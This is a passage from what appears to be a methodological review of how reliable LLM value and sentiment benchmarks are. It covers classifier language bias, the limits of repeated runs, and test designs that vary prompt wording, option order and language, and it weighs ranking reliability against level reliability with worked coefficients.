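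The scorer can also distort comparisons between languages. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages, using a classifier to score how positive or negative each answer was. Language accounted for 26% of the variance in the scores and brand for 1.5%. This looks like strong evidence that models describe companies differently in different languages, but the classifier could account for some of the difference.

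Almost all of that language effect depended on English. The classifier marked 36% of the English answers as negative and 0.7% of the others, and without English the share due to language fell to 5%. The English answers may have been more negative, or the classifier may have handled English differently. English was the only one of the eight languages in the data used to train it for sentiment, and those training texts were tweets rather than long answers. Żatuchin concludes that the two explanations can't be separated with these data. That would require people to label a sample of answers in each language.

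### Why repeated runs don't help much

Asking every question again is the easiest way to use more model calls, but it averages out only the randomness in a model's answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Żatuchin in which going from one run to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. These figures imply that run-to-run noise made up about 5% of the variance for a single run. Even unlimited runs would have raised the coefficient only to 0.366, because the variance from other facets would remain.

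The figures now have weak support. They probably come from an earlier version of the sentiment study, and Żatuchin has since removed its reliability tables. The calculation extrapolated beyond the three repeated prompts and had no uncertainty intervals. It still follows from the formula that repeating prompts can raise reliability only up to a limit, but testers have to estimate that limit from their own data.

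*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how much the coefficient can depend on which questions are compared. Żatuchin counted the brands that models named in their recommendations. Five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question about gifts, put to Gemini. A few runs can tell different questions apart because the number of brands named varies widely between them, and it varies much less between versions of the same question.

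The first version of that paper had recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 15 for a coefficient of 0.81. Żatuchin withdrew the recommendations after discovering that the figures behind them came from synthetic data. The corrected version has a rule based on a pilot:

runs needed for a reliability of 0.80 = 4 × variance between runs / variance between the things compared

The rule comes from setting the reliability formula equal to 0.80, where the remaining noise is a quarter of the real variance. For the 250 questions, it gives 4 × 0.080/0.414, or 0.8, so one run is enough. In a value benchmark that compares models, the same rule gives the number of runs needed for one fixed set of questions and one prompt. Any remaining budget should go to other facets.

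### Designs to use instead

| Design | Extra queries | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Folds by topic or question source | None | Labelling the questions |
| Parallel wordings | None if each question gets one wording, otherwise one full pass per added wording | Writing and checking the wordings |
| Swapped options | None if half the questions are swapped, otherwise one full pass | Very little |
| Second language | One full pass | Translation, and checking the scorer in both languages |
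| Second scorer | No new answers, but a second scoring of each | Human labels for a sample |
| Repeat after a model update | One full pass per update | Saving every prompt and setting |

**Folds by topic or source** are the obvious first step because they need no new data. AdAEM's claim to be independent of topic would also require a test with topic folds. A benchmark may have only a few topics, which makes alpha over topic folds imprecise, so the tester should also publish the correlation between each pair of topics. These correlations would show whether a low average is due to one odd topic.

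With only four question collections, Chetvergov and colleagues used a simpler rule. They reported a finding as general only if it had the same direction in at least three of the four collections and didn't reverse when they left any one out. In every collection, models tended to choose the response they had rated higher, but the median effect was about half as large on *Value Portrait* as on the other three. Testing on *Value Portrait* alone would therefore have understated the effect found in the other collections.

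**Parallel wordings** can differ only so much before they become separate tests. Choi and colleagues allow only small edits, and argue that a restructured prompt is a new instrument that needs its own check. That makes sense for someone who will always use one prompt, but a published ranking needs broader variation because its readers will use their own prompts. Rewording can spoil a good question, though. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of survey questions in which the least stable item had a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45 when reworded and 0.95 in its original form. People should therefore check that the new wordings still mean the same thing.

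**Swapping the order of the options** takes little effort and is usually worthwhile. Option order changed the choices of all 18 configurations that Chetvergov and colleagues could test for it, by up to 16 percentage points. The shifts went in both directions, so they can change how models rank. For a fixed number of runs, swapping is also more useful than repeating the same order. In one comparison that Didenko and colleagues describe, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people 62.5% of the time with swapped orders and 60.9% with the same number of repeats in one order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%.

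**Testing in a second language** requires the same questions in both languages, so that the tester can compare each model's answers pair by pair. Otherwise, a difference between the questions would look like a language effect. The tester also has to decide whether language is a source of error. A company that serves customers in Polish and English may want to know whether a model expresses different values in each, and averaging the two would hide any difference.

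**A repeat after an update** is the only one of these designs that tests whether scores change with the date of testing. It needs two runs before the update, to measure ordinary variation, and one after. If scores clearly differ more across the update than between the first two runs, the update probably changed them. That change counts as unreliability if the scores rank products that people will use for a year, but not in a study of one fixed version, where the updated model is a different respondent.

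A tester can vary wording, order and language together without asking every question under every combination. Eight wordings, two orders and two languages make 32 combinations, so asking 3,200 questions under all of them takes 102,400 answers per model. Randomly assigning 100 different questions to each combination takes only 3,200. This smaller design can't show how answers to a particular question change with the wording. It also can't make up for having only two languages, because the model-by-language variance is still divided by two, however many questions there are.

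### When ranks hold but levels move

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark is stable when a change of conditions alters its scores but not its ranking. Didenko and colleagues accept the ranking as stable but reject the claim that scores mean the same thing in every condition. They contrast this with a study by Trhlik and colleagues, which compared nine models on eleven emotional and personality traits in five deployment contexts. W averaged 0.66 in that study, within the range that GYROval found across roles, but Trhlik and colleagues concluded that the rankings varied with context and that no single context is a neutral baseline.

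Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of standard. Didenko and colleagues compare W with chance, while Trhlik and colleagues compare it with perfect agreement, and a W of about 0.7 is far from both. The panels also differ. The median difference between models in the other study was 0.3 percentage points, so almost any disturbance could reorder them, while the models in GYROval ranged from 55% to 84% on the counted side. Neither standard shows whether two particular models would change places, which depends on how the gap between them compares with how much each model's score moves.

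Generalizability theory has separate coefficients for claims about rankings and claims about levels. The ranking coefficient counts only effects that reorder the models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains that the level coefficient also counts effects that move all the scores together. In the earlier example, suppose the prompt effect has a variance of 16 and the question effect has a variance of 400.

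| | One prompt | Eight prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the ranking | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Reliability of the levels | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Standard error of one model's score | 4.5 points | 1.7 points |

A standard error calculated from random folds under one prompt would be only 0.7 points, because it reflects only variation across questions. The company with a 20% limit on appeals to power could see a score of 17%, with a fold-based 95% interval from about 15.6% to 18.4%, and approve a model that would exceed the limit under another reasonable prompt.

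Stable ranks are enough for someone who wants the more traditional of two models for use under conditions like those tested, but not for someone who has to keep a score within a limit or who quotes a score as a description of the model. The ranking can also be trusted only if the models' scores move together when the role changes, and in GYROval they didn't. Mistral Medium 3.1's scores varied by at most 9 points between roles on either scale, so its average is a fair guide to how it answers in any of them. The scores of A-vibe, a Russian model, varied by 39 points on the emancipative scale and 50 on the secular one, so its average is a poor guide to how it answers in any role.
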